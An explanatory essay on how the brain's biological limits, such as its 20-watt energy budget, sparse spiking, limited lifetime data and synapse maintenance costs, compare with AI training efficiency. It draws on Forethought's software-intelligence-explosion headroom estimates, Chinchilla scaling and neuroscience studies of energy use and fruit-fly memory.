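# How the brain's biological limits constrain learning, and what AI could gain without them

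## How the brain's limits enter estimates of AI progress

The human brain has roughly 86 billion nerve cells, called neurons, which signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike acts on the next neuron through a connection called a synapse, and a strong synapse affects the receiving neuron more than a weak one. An adult brain has on the order of 10^14 (100 trillion) synapses. Experience strengthens some synapses and weakens others. Neuroscientists call lasting changes of this kind plasticity and regard them as the physical basis of learning.

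Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI, loosely copy this arrangement. A network contains many numbers, called parameters, that set how strongly each simple unit influences the next. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to improve the network's outputs. Researchers often compare a parameter to a synapse, but the comparison is loose because a synapse is a living structure with its own chemistry. They measure the computation used in training in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second.

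The brain learns under biological limits that computers do not share. It runs on about 20 watts, its signals are slow and noisy, it sleeps for about a third of its life, its circuits mature on a fixed schedule, and it forgets much of what it takes in. These limits come from the brain's cells, energy supply and development, not from its learning algorithm. They matter to AI forecasters because human learning is the obvious benchmark for how efficient AI training could become. Some forecasters start from that benchmark and add a further gain for machines without the brain's limits, but how much they should add is far from settled.

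Learning can become more efficient or faster. Training efficiency is how much capability a learner gains per FLOP spent on learning. Sample efficiency is how much it gains per unit of data or experience. Throughput is how much computation or learning gets done per second, regardless of efficiency. Chips that run twice as fast double throughput without changing either efficiency. Training a network four times on the same text yields almost as much as training it once on four times as much fresh text, so repetition raises sample efficiency without saving computation.

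### From AI training to human learning

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made the most explicit estimate of this kind in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. They ask how fast and how far AI would improve once AI systems take over AI research, if the stock of computer chips stayed fixed and all further progress had to come from software, which here includes training data as well as algorithms. The answer depends partly on headroom, meaning how much more efficient AI learning could become before reaching a practical limit. Davidson and Houlden measure headroom in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of training efficiency. They first estimate the efficiency gap between AI training and human learning, then the gap between human learning and the practical limit.

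Lifetime learning is all the learning one brain does from birth to expert adulthood. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s and learns for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, lifetime learning takes about 10^24 FLOP.

On the machine side, the estimate starts with the first AI able to replace every human researcher at an AI company. Replacing them here means running thirty AI systems for each person, each as capable as that person and thinking thirty times as fast. The estimate assumes that training this AI takes 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in the field, thinks the largest company could manage by the end of the decade.

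Comparing the two figures makes sense only if the finished learners are equally good, so Davidson and Houlden assume that the trained AI does as much useful research per FLOP as an expert's brain. This fits their scenario, in which a company that uses 10^21 FLOP/s to run its AI could run the equivalent of a million brains. If the company had 1,000 human researchers, it could run the equivalent of about thirty copies of each at thirty times human speed. Under the assumption of equal performance, AI training is 10,000 times less efficient than human learning, because the AI used that much more computation to learn the same work.

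The estimates of the compute used in human lifetime learning and in AI training are both uncertain, and Davidson and Houlden give a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude around their figure of 4 for the gap. If the brain does 10^14 FLOP/s, lifetime learning takes 10^23 FLOP and the gap grows by one order of magnitude; at 10^16 FLOP/s, it shrinks by one. The gap also depends on the assumed AI training compute. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note published five months earlier, starts from a hypothetical "GPT-6" that takes 10^29 FLOP to train, which makes the gap five orders of magnitude.

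### From human learning to the ceiling

Davidson and Houlden list seven ways AI could learn better than the brain does, and guess how large each gain would be.

| Source of improvement over the brain | Guessed gain | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| The brain gets too little data for its size | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 |
| Little of a person's experience bears on the job | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
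| Data could be of higher quality | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Brain algorithms must satisfy physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 |
| People vary, so better brains are possible | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Fundamental improvements in the learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| AI copies could coordinate better than people | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| All together | | 4 to 14 |

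Because the gains multiply, their orders of magnitude add, for a total of 4 to 14. Davidson and Houlden found the top of that range extremely high and suspected that some gains were counted under two headings, so they lowered the top to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude of headroom below the brain's level gives a total of 6 to 16.

Most of the brain's hardware limits enter the estimate through the row on physical constraints, where Davidson and Houlden name three. The brain's parts are spread through three-dimensional space and messages travel slowly between them, which restricts the algorithms that can work there. The brain also cannot share weights, which would mean using one set of connection strengths in several places at once, as the transformer networks behind today's language models do. Finally, each synapse changes according to what happens near it, whereas the usual training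 method for AI works out how every parameter in the network contributed to an error and corrects them all together.

The same passage gives reasons for not making the number too large. The chips that train advanced AI will have their own constraints, such as how fast they can fetch data from memory. Evolution also shaped the brain's hardware and algorithm together over a very long time, which software research on existing chips cannot do. "It's hard to know how significant this will be overall," they write, and they settle on 3 to 100 times.

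That single range covers distance, slow communication, unshared weights and local updates. Davidson and Houlden give no separate number for the energy supply, noise, sleep, the schedule of maturation or forgetting. Sleep does enter indirectly through their lower figure for irrelevant experience, a factor of 3, which compares a person who studies for eight hours a day with an AI that could study for twenty-four. The benchmark of 10^24 FLOP counts every second of thirty years, including sleep.

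Lifespan enters as well, under the heading of data, and it carries the largest number in the table. The argument rests on the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that researchers at DeepMind fitted in 2022 to the results of many training runs. It predicts a language model's loss, the size of its errors in predicting text, from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D (a token is a word or a piece of one):

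L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

E is the error that no model can remove, and A and B are constants of roughly equal size. For a fixed amount of computation, loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter. If each synapse counts as a parameter and each second of life as one data point, the brain has 10^14 parameters and 10^9 data points, or only one data point for every 100,000 parameters. Davidson and Houlden report a calculation by the researcher Tamay Besiroglu that, if the law held for brains, a learner with the best ratio of data to parameters could match the brain with 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation. They attribute the imbalance to biology, since no organism lives long enough to learn for thousands of years.

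With the formula's published constants, the well-proportioned learner that matches the brain has about 250 million parameters and sees about 8 billion data points. That is smaller than the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which nobody considers the equal of an educated adult. So the brain does not follow this formula, and the figure of 4.5 has little support as a measurement. Davidson and Houlden concede that the brain may follow a quite different law, which is presumably why their range starts at 10. Still, a learner with far more capacity than experience probably leaves some capacity idle, so a weaker version of the argument is more plausible. Even then, the smaller learner would save computation but need eight times as much data as the brain gets, or over 250 years of life at one data point per second.

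### How firm the numbers are

Davidson says he estimated the gains beyond the brain by asking various people how learning could become more efficient than the brain's and how large they guessed each gain to be. He then had others review the results. He included the row on fundamental improvements because a reviewer pointed out that there could be improvements nobody had listed.

One reader objected that nothing in the paper rules out much larger values, such as better data helping by 3,000 or three million times instead of 300. Known physical limits on computation barely constrain the answer. Davidson largely agreed, replying that the true uncertainty is wider than his ranges but that a rough guess from informed people still carries some information. The paper now warns that the gains from physical constraints and from fundamental improvements could plausibly exceed its upper figures. The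 range of 3 to 100 is therefore a summary of opinion, with no experimental support for either end.

Another reader checked the addition. The paper had originally given the upper sum as 12 orders of magnitude, and the reader got 14. Davidson corrected the sum, kept 10 as the ceiling in the main results, and reran the simulation with a ceiling of 16 to see how much it mattered. The chance of packing more than three years of AI progress into one year hardly moved. The chance of packing in more than ten years rose by about ten percentage points, from a base of about 15%. (A year of progress here means a tenfold increase in effective computation, the recent annual pace, so each order of magnitude of headroom is worth one year.)

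This pattern follows from the model's structure. The model tracks how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and progress speeds up only while that number is above 1. The number falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the ceiling. From the median starting value of 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling. With 11 orders of magnitude of headroom, acceleration ends after a little under two orders of magnitude of improvement. A higher ceiling delays that point somewhat and affects the extreme outcomes most.

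Past gains in training efficiency are only a weak check on the headroom estimate. Davidson and Houlden note that Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2 rose by two orders of magnitude over three years, and found no much larger gains over any period. But that measures how much less computation developers need to reach a fixed level of capability, and the amount needed cannot fall indefinitely. The headroom estimate concerns how much more capability they could get from a fixed amount of computation, and there is much less evidence on that.

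Much of AI's past progress may also have come from better data rather than better learning algorithms. OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* summarizes a small-scale study of the open training recipes of 2019 to 2025, which found that data accounted for most of the improvement. In a later article for Forethought, Davidson accepts that better data may account for a large part of what forecasters record as algorithmic progress. If so, the trend is weak evidence of how much a learner gains without the brain's physical constraints.

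The pace has increased since the estimate appeared. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models on a fixed set of the company's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. One order of magnitude may now take much less than a year. However, the loss figures alone do not show how much of the speedup came from better software and how much from more computation, or where the ceiling lies.

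### Three questions to ask of each limit

A range as broad as 3 to 100 times is hard to improve while it lumps several limits together. Taking them one at a time helps, with the same three questions for each:

- Would removing the limit save computation, data, time or energy?
- Could the same learning algorithm run without it?
- Do today's AI systems already lack it?

Davidson and Houlden define headroom in terms of computation, so saving time alone does not add to it. Suppose a computer ran an exact copy of a brain's learning process at ten times the speed. The copy would reach expertise in three years instead of thirty, but would still need the same 10^24 FLOP and the same amount of experience. Throughput would rise tenfold with no change in training efficiency. Faster signals therefore give a forecaster no reason to add an order of magnitude of headroom.

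A limit belongs to the brain's hardware, rather than its learning rule (the procedure that decides how each connection changes after experience), if the same algorithm could run without it. Signal speed is a hardware limit by this test, at least in the thought experiment, because a faster copy of the brain would compute exactly what the original did. But a brain whose synapses responded to errors anywhere in the network would be following a different learning rule, so local updating is not purely a hardware limit. The gain from lifting it cannot be distinguished from the gain from a better algorithm. This is one place where the table may count the same improvement twice, once under physical constraints and once under fundamental improvements.

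AI may have less to gain from avoiding a biological limit if it already does so. Language models have always trained without sleep and with shared weights and non-local updates, so the assumed 10^28 FLOP of training compute already reflects any benefit these freedoms give current methods. Any further gain would have to come from combining them with whatever makes the brain efficient. That combination might not be possible, because some of the brain's apparent handicaps could be part of how it learns so much from so little data.

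### The data gap

Freedom from biological limits has not been enough to make machines learn from as little data as people do. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, compares the two in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, using figures for 2026. He estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour encounters about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, approaching a million times as many. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if the sixteen years before that count as training, Patel estimates that the teenager needs three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars. The usual reply is that the two learners start from different places, because the teenager already has a working knowledge of objects, motion and other people, on top of whatever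 evolution built in, while the network starts from random numbers.

There is good evidence that prior knowledge speeds up learning. In a 2018 experiment, Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple video game, then disguised things that players normally recognize, such as ladders, monsters and keys. Hiding the main visual cues together raised the time people needed to finish from under two minutes to over twenty. Trained networks benefit from prior knowledge too. A large language model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example, much as a child learns a new word for a kind of animal they can already tell apart from others.

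People disagree about how much of the gap this explains. Patel argues that evolution cannot have supplied the equivalent of a trained network, because the genome is far too small to hold the terabytes of parameters in a leading model. Evolution could still have supplied a good learning procedure and good innate goals, which take up much less room. He adds that a model already trained on most of the internet still needs large amounts of expert data for each new skill, while an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language.

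Sensory data is another possible explanation for the gap, though its volume is unlikely to account for it. Children see and touch the things that words refer to, which a count of text leaves out. By one calculation, a 12-year-old has received about fifteen times as much information through the eyes as a leading model's text corpus contains. But people born blind or deaf develop the same general intelligence as anyone else, as Patel points out.

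The brain's size can explain only a small part of why it needs thousands of times less data than AI models, or even less. Larger networks learn more from each token, and by Patel's figures the brain has about twenty times as many synapses as a leading model has parameters. But in the Chinchilla formula, parameters and data contribute separately to the loss, so even an infinitely large network would still need about a tenth as much data as a well-proportioned one to reach the same result.

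A result from November 2026 narrows the gap between how much data AI and people need for one early skill. Anastasia Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026), in the Russian science magazine *N + 1*, described a network that learned from audio recordings of the speech around infants in their first thousand days. Given only as much language as a child hears, the network expanded its vocabulary at the same pace as real children, though early vocabulary is a long way from adult expertise. In his later Forethought article, Davidson expects that when AI first matches human researchers, it will still need much more data than people to learn a new skill, but will make up for it with speed, numbers and breadth of knowledge.

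## The 20-watt budget and what more power would buy

The adult brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, or 17 to 20 watts. It stores very little fuel, so neurons depend on what the blood brings them from moment to moment. Larios, Sullere and Gu (2025), in *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, explain that the body holds total blood flow to the brain roughly constant and directs more of it to active neurons by widening the small arteries near them.

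Developers can give a machine as much power as they can pay for, so energy is an obvious place to look for gains over the brain. The size of those gains depends on what the brain uses its energy for.

### Where the energy goes

Cells get energy by breaking down a small molecule called ATP, which they make mostly from glucose. Neurons use much of their ATP to move ions, or charged atoms, across their outer membranes. A protein called the sodium-potassium pump uses one ATP molecule to push three sodium ions out and pull two potassium ions in. The resulting imbalance keeps the inside of the cell about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside, a difference called the resting potential. Ions leak back through the membrane, so the pump has to keep working even when the neuron isn't firing.

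A spike uses this imbalance. Channels in the membrane open, sodium rushes in, and the change in voltage travels along the axon, the neuron's output fiber. At each synapse, it may trigger the release of a chemical transmitter, which opens channels in the receiving neuron and lets more ions flow. Pumps in both cells then restore the imbalance, and nearby cells recycle the transmitter. Neurons also need energy for housekeeping, such as building proteins and carrying materials along their fibers.

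In 2001 David Attwell and Simon Laughlin estimated each process's share of the energy used by a rat's grey matter, the tissue that holds the cell bodies and most of the synapses. They based their figure for the energy used by a spike on the squid giant axon, where sodium and potassium channels are open at the same time, so much of the flow cancels out and energy is wasted. Mammalian channels overlap less, so their spikes waste less energy. *Synapses* (Faria-Pereira and Morais, 2022) reports a later energy budget that corrects for this, and *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent one.

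| Use of energy in grey matter | Attwell and Laughlin | Faria-Pereira and Morais | Jamadar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic transmission | 40% | 43% | 61% |
| Spikes | 47% | 17% | 9% |
| Resting potentials | 13% | 15% | 20% |
| Housekeeping | not counted | 25% | 11% |

Receiving signals now seems to use much more energy than sending them. White matter, which consists mainly of long-distance axons, uses far less energy per gram than gray matter, and over 80% of that energy goes to maintaining resting potentials and basic cell maintenance.

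### How many spikes the supply can support

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, used this kind of accounting to work out how active the human neocortex can be. The neocortex is the folded outer layer of the brain, which handles perception, language and planning. Brain scans show that each gram burns about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per minute. At 30 ATP molecules per glucose molecule, the whole 475-gram neocortex gets 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules per minute.

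Drugs that block the sodium-potassium pump cut the brain's energy use by about half, so Lennie assigned half the energy supply, 1.7 × 10^21 ATP molecules per minute, to the pump. Maintaining resting potentials uses 1.3 × 10^21 of these, which leaves 3.9 × 10^20 for restoring the ion balance after spikes.

For the cost of a single spike, Lennie scaled up Attwell and Laughlin's rat neuron to human size, with 17,500 synapses and ten centimeters of axon within the grey matter. He assumed that half the synapses fail to respond to any given spike. The total came to 2.4 billion ATP molecules, of which 52% pays for currents in the receiving neurons and 33% for sending the spike along the axon. The pump's part of the bill is 2.2 billion. Spread over 19 billion neurons, the energy left for spikes supports an average of 0.16 spikes per second, or one spike per neuron every six seconds. (In a check of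 the arithmetic, AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) treats the switch from 2.4 to 2.2 billion as a small error. But the lower figure simply leaves out releasing and recycling transmitter, which the pump does not pay for.)

Neurons that take part in a task fire much faster than the average of 0.16 spikes per second. Lennie took ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, a rate of 50 per second, as a strong signal. At that average, only 1 neuron in 312 can signal strongly at any moment, and only if all the others are silent.

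The estimate is sensitive to the pump's share of the energy supply, because the energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers. If the pump took 40% of the supply instead of 50%, the average would fall to 0.02 spikes per second, and at 60% it would rise to 0.30. When Lennie combined several assumptions that allow more spikes, including less reliable synapses, higher glucose use and a larger share for the pump, the average rose to 0.94 spikes per second, enough for about 1 neuron in 53 to signal strongly. The squid correction matters less, because even if spikes used no energy traveling along the fibers, the currents in the receiving neurons would keep the average below 0.3.

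Neuroscientists often quote a much higher average of about four spikes per second, the rate that Attwell and Laughlin assumed for rats. By Lennie's figures, a human neocortex firing at that rate would need more energy than the whole brain uses, even under his generous assumptions. Recordings probably exaggerate the average because electrodes detect active neurons more easily than silent ones. AI Impacts concludes that cortical neurons are unlikely to average much more than one spike per second.

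The energy supply therefore limits how much of the brain can work hard at once. When people go from darkness to watching a flickering pattern, glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50%. Lennie estimated that this increase would let between 1 in 63 and 1 in 25 neurons signal strongly. If 3% of neurons signaled strongly wherever the cortex was active, less than a tenth of the cortex could be active at once. Lennie suggested that this is one reason the brain needs selective attention.

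### The cost of mental effort

Jamadar and colleagues found that demanding, goal-directed tasks raise the brain's glucose use only about 5% above its resting level. *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* (2025), another review, gives the same figure. Consumption in the regions a task engages can rise by as much as 50%, but it often falls elsewhere, and some experiments found no change in the brain as a whole. In one laboratory study, professional chess players did not use significantly more energy during a match than while sitting at rest.

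Five percent of 20 watts is one watt, so an hour of concentrated study uses an extra 3,600 joules, less than one food calorie. Ten thousand hours of practice would use about 8,600 extra calories, roughly four days' food, so running out of calories is not why people with enough to eat stop studying.

People do stop studying because they get tired, and energy may be the indirect cause. Zahid Padamsey, a neuroscientist interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?*, argues that mental fatigue evolved to save calories when food was scarce. Twenty days of continuous focus would use an extra day's worth of the brain's energy, which could matter to someone close to starvation. If he is right, a machine can study for longer because it has no such mechanism. Davidson and Houlden's estimate already includes a factor of 3 for longer study hours.

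An increase as small as 5% would also be expected if the brain were already working at its limit, because total energy use cannot rise much when the supply is nearly fixed. The figure is therefore not evidence that the brain has energy to spare. The drop in other regions during a task fits with the brain being at its limit.

The other 95% covers more than maintenance, since Jamadar and colleagues include memory consolidation in the baseline. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) suggests that brains save energy during active tasks by making as much use as possible of background activity. Learning may therefore use more energy than the increase during study. It also seems to use more than other thinking, since energy use is typically highest while people learn a completely new skill and can return to its baseline after training.

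### Ten times the power

Lifetime learning at 10^15 FLOP/s and 20 watts takes about 10^9 seconds and 2 × 10^10 joules, or about 5,600 kilowatt-hours. This is roughly half the electricity an American household uses in a year.

Extra power would raise only throughput. A copy of the brain that ran ten times as fast on 200 watts would do the same learning in a tenth of the time, so it would still use 2 × 10^10 joules. The 200 watts could instead run ten copies at normal speed, each using that same amount of energy.

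Energy per operation also explains little of the energy gap between AI training and human learning. Forethought puts current chips at about 10^13 FLOP per joule, so a training run of 10^28 FLOP takes 10^15 joules, or 50,000 times as much energy as a human's lifetime learning. The training run uses 10,000 times as many operations, and each operation takes only five times as much energy.

A living brain would get more activity out of extra power than such a copy, because most of the brain's energy goes to processes that do not depend on how often neurons fire. By Lennie's figures, ten times as many spikes would little more than double the energy use of the neocortex, which accounts for 44% of the brain's total. A tenfold increase in spikes would therefore take about ten extra watts.

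It is less clear that the extra spikes would improve learning. According to Padamsey, a neuron sends the most information per second at about 250 spikes per second, but the most information per ATP molecule at under ten. More power would therefore let neurons send more information, but less per ATP molecule. In theoretical models, when spikes use a lot of energy, the most energy-efficient way to represent something is to activate only 1% to 4% of the neurons in a group. If spikes used less energy, more neurons could be active at once, but that would raise training efficiency only if the brain then learned more from each operation, and there is little evidence that it would.

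### Larger networks and less data

More power could also support a larger network, and the case for a learning gain is stronger there because larger networks need less data. The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much less. Enlarging the network shrinks the formula's parameter term, A/N^0.34, but doesn't change its data term, B/D^0.28.

For a given amount of computation, which is proportional to N times D, the loss is lowest when a 1% increase in N would reduce it as much as a 1% increase in D. With the unrounded exponents of 0.339 and 0.285, the parameter term is then 0.84 times as large as the data term. In an infinitely large network the parameter term disappears, so the data term can grow to 1.84 times its original size without raising the loss above its original value. The amount of data can therefore shrink by a factor of 1.84^(1/0.285), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds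 to ten in *The data black hole at the center of AI*.

Smaller increases in size get a good part of the benefit, but at a growing cost in computation:

| Size of network | Data needed for the same loss | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 1 |
| 10 times larger | 27% | 2.7 times as much |
| 100 times larger | 17% | 17 times as much |
| Unlimited | 12% | unlimited |

Enlarging a well-proportioned network therefore raises its sample efficiency but lowers its training efficiency. This is worth doing when experience is scarce and computation is plentiful, though it does not increase headroom.

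The result depends little on the details of the fit. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, corrected the exponents to 0.348 and 0.366, which lowers the maximum saving from 8.5 to about 7. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the fit hardly changes under three ways of counting a model's parameters.

The formula predicts that the brain would gain almost nothing from more synapses. With 10^14 parameters and 10^9 data points, the parameter term is less than 1% of the data term, so a brain with ten times as many synapses would need only about 1% less data. By the same logic, the AI researcher Jacob Cannell has claimed that the human brain is already too big for the data of one lifetime. In *Chinchilla scaling already suggests the human brain is too big*, a reader objects that applying a formula for language models to people is "a bizarre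 connection". The objection is fair, because the formula is a poor fit for what people can do.

Chinchilla may be a poor guide even to artificial networks when data is scarce, because the researchers who fitted it were trying to save computation. The writer Gwern Branwen makes this point in *scaling hypothesis 2 are humans just more over parameterized*, a LessWrong forum discussion, and calls extrapolating from Chinchilla "a loose lower bound" on how sample-efficient networks could be. Gwern's essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that people learn from little data because their brains are enormous relative to the amount they experience, and change quickly in response to it. Nobody seems to have trained a network with trillions of parameters on as little text as a person encounters, so the idea is untested at that scale.

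Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, ran the experiment on a small scale. They trained models on 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's estimate of what a person hears and reads by adulthood. With standard settings, enlarging the network or repeating the text more often eventually made the results worse, because the network fitted the quirks of its training text. When they strengthened weight decay, which steadily pulls every parameter toward zero, to as much as about thirty times the usual level, the loss kept falling as the network grew.

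Combining the predictions of several separately trained networks helped even more. Kim and colleagues estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size. Running many networks at once takes a lot of power, but they found that a single small network could learn from a group of eight and keep 83% of the benefit. A brain has no obvious way to train eight copies of itself and combine what they learn.

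These savings come on top of the standard recipe's gains from size and repetition. But the combined factor is only 44 (5.17 times the formula's 8.5), while people need thousands of times less data than current models, or even less.

### How far brains and chips are from the physical limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for computing. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, or about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. Forethought assumes that one operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, since two numbers go in and one comes out. The limit is then 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, about six and a half orders of magnitude above current chips.

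Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, argues that the practical limit on efficiency is much lower and that the brain is already close to it. At the Landauer minimum, a bit either comes out wrong half the time or takes forever to switch. Switching reliably at a useful speed takes up to about fifty times more energy. Cannell treats every nanometer of wire as a device that uses this much energy for each bit passing through it. The result is close to the energy real chips use to move data, and it implies that the brain's wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

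The synapses need about as much again, another 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain, if each multiplies signals with 8-bit precision. Keeping random variation small enough for that precision takes about 100,000 charged particles per operation. The real brain uses 10 to 20 watts, so Cannell concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size. Lennie's data give the synapse estimate some support. The charge crossing the membrane at an active synapse equals about 420,000 sodium ions, only four times Cannell's minimum.

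That minimum depends heavily on the assumed precision. Each bit of precision given up cuts the number of particles needed by a factor of four. Cannell cites measurements that put the average precision of some synapses at about five bits. At that precision, the minimum is 64 times lower and the brain is about 250 times above it. The argument about wires has a different weakness. Moving a bit does not erase it, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy per nanometer. Light carries bits over long distances with far less energy than wires do. Cannell accepts this but considers optical parts too bulky for the short connections inside a chip, an engineering limit that could change. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go below the Landauer minimum. Cannell partly rewrote the argument in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* after a reader called DaemonicSigil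 challenged the efficiency claims.

The two sides are closer than they sound:

| | FLOP per joule | Compared with current chips |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI chips | 10^13 | 1 |
| Brain, at 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts | 5 × 10^13 | 5 |
| Cannell's minimum for an 8-bit multiplication | 6 × 10^14 | 60 |
| Current type of chip, fully improved | 2 × 10^15 | 200 |
| Landauer limit | 3 × 10^19 | 3 million |

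The fourth row uses Epoch AI's estimate that the current type of chip could improve about 200-fold. Cannell's minimum is within a factor of about three of that estimate, so the disagreement is about the roughly four orders of magnitude beyond it, which would require a different kind of computer.

The brain's place in the table is uncertain because it depends on how many operations we count for each spike that arrives at a synapse. The neocortex has about 3 × 10^14 synapses, so at 0.16 spikes per second, about 5 × 10^13 spikes arrive every second. A figure of 10^15 FLOP/s implies about twenty operations per arrival. If each arrival counted as one operation, the neocortex would perform about 6 × 10^12 operations per joule, slightly fewer than a current chip.

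These figures also leave out the energy used to move data, where the brain's advantage is clearest. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. A synapse stores its strength where it acts on the signal, so the brain never has to fetch it. Cannell calculates that reading a brain's worth of connection strengths from a graphics chip's external memory 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts.

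AI developers reduce this energy use by fetching each parameter once and applying it to many inputs together. This works well when a model trains on thousands of documents in parallel, but it would help much less with a learner that had one experience at a time, as a person does.

None of this changes how much software could improve, which Davidson and Houlden estimate assuming a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* therefore counts the six orders of magnitude from better chips separately from software gains. If Cannell is right, hardware will stop improving much sooner, but a better learning algorithm would still save just as many operations.

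### Algorithms shaped by scarcity

Some of the ways evolution found to work within the brain's energy budget might also be useful to machines with plenty of power. One candidate is the dendrite, the branching structure that receives a neuron's inputs. Each branch can process its own inputs before passing on a result, and many researchers thought this let neurons learn more than the simple units in artificial networks. Wu and colleagues tested this by building branches into the units of an image-recognition network, while keeping the number of parameters and the computation the same. The branched networks learned about as well as ordinary ones, but with as few as a quarter of the units. Fewer units send fewer signals, so in these tests the branches reduced communication between units but improved learning little, if at all.

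Many neuroscientists believe the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and suppresses whatever it predicted correctly, so that mainly the surprises get through. They call this predictive coding. In *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) asked whether a shortage of energy could produce predictive coding without any built-in machinery for prediction.

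In one experiment, researchers showed neural networks sequences of handwritten digits in counting order, starting from a random digit and going from nine back to zero. Each of the 784 units received the brightness of one pixel. Training could not reduce this input and could change only the connections among the units. It pushed the total input to each unit, from the pixel and the other units together, as close to zero as possible. The size of this total stood in for the energy used by spikes and synaptic transmission.

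The networks learned to predict the next digit and send inhibitory signals matching its shape, which canceled much of the input. Their predictions became sharper as a sequence went on. Some units specialized in predicting and others in responding to unexpected input. When Ali and colleagues disabled the predicting units, the networks could no longer use the earlier digits and used a blurry average of all digits instead.

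Scarcity did not always lead to prediction, though. Networks trained on a different measure of energy, which penalized their output and the size of their connections, used about as little energy but did so through broad inhibition. The networks that did learn to predict also had prediction nearly built into their goal, because a network can cancel an input it cannot turn down only by predicting it. Ali and colleagues note that changing one sign in their energy measure turns it into a measure of prediction error.

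The experiment still makes it plausible that a tight energy budget pushed brains toward a useful way of learning. But developers can get the benefit without limiting energy, because they already train language models directly on prediction error by having them guess the next token.

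## The energy cost of storing a memory

The energy budgets for grey matter don't include a separate estimate for learning. But changing a synapse uses energy, and experiments on fruit flies suggest that making the change last can use enough to shorten an underfed fly's life. If storing memories were as demanding for humans, energy might limit how much people can learn, and a machine with plenty of power would have an advantage.

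### What a lasting change requires

Most excitatory synapses, the kind that push the receiving neuron toward firing, sit on tiny bulges called spines. When the neurons on both sides are active together, calcium flows into the spine and switches on enzymes that attach phosphate groups to its proteins. This reaction, called phosphorylation, uses one ATP molecule for each phosphate group attached. It strengthens the synapse by causing more receptors to move to the spine's surface and the spine to grow.

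Neuroscientists call the result long-term potentiation, or LTP. Its early phase lasts from minutes to several hours and doesn't need new proteins, but its late phase does. The synapse then needs upkeep for as long as the memory lasts, because it replaces half its proteins about every four days, according to data from rats and other animals collected in *Metabolic constraints on synaptic learning and memory* (Karbowski, 2019).

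Fruit flies have a similar pair of memory types. Long-term memory lasts for weeks and needs new proteins. *What could evolve in the evolution of memory?* explains that these proteins stabilize the memory by physically changing the strength or number of connections. Anesthesia-resistant memory needs no new proteins and fades within a few days. A fly forms long-term memory after several training sessions with rests in between, and anesthesia-resistant memory after a single session or several without rests. Another review, *Anesthesia Resistant Memories in Drosophila, a Working Perspective*, lists extra energy demand only for long-term memory.

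### The fruit-fly experiments

Mery and Kawecki (2005), in *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, trained flies to associate an odor with a mechanical shock, then deprived them of food and water. After accounting for the separate effects of the odor and the shock, flies that had formed a long-term memory died about 20% sooner than control flies, or roughly four and a half hours. Flies that had formed anesthesia-resistant memory showed no detectable reduction in survival time.

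Plaçais and Preat (2013) showed in *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory* that starving flies save this energy. They withheld food for 21 hours before training and 24 hours after it, this time pairing the odor with electric shocks. The flies still remembered the odor a day later, but through anesthesia-resistant memory, which takes less energy to form. A drug that blocks protein synthesis impaired memory only in fed flies, while a drug that impairs anesthesia-resistant memory had an effect only in starved ones. Feeding starved flies sugar just before training restored long-term memory.

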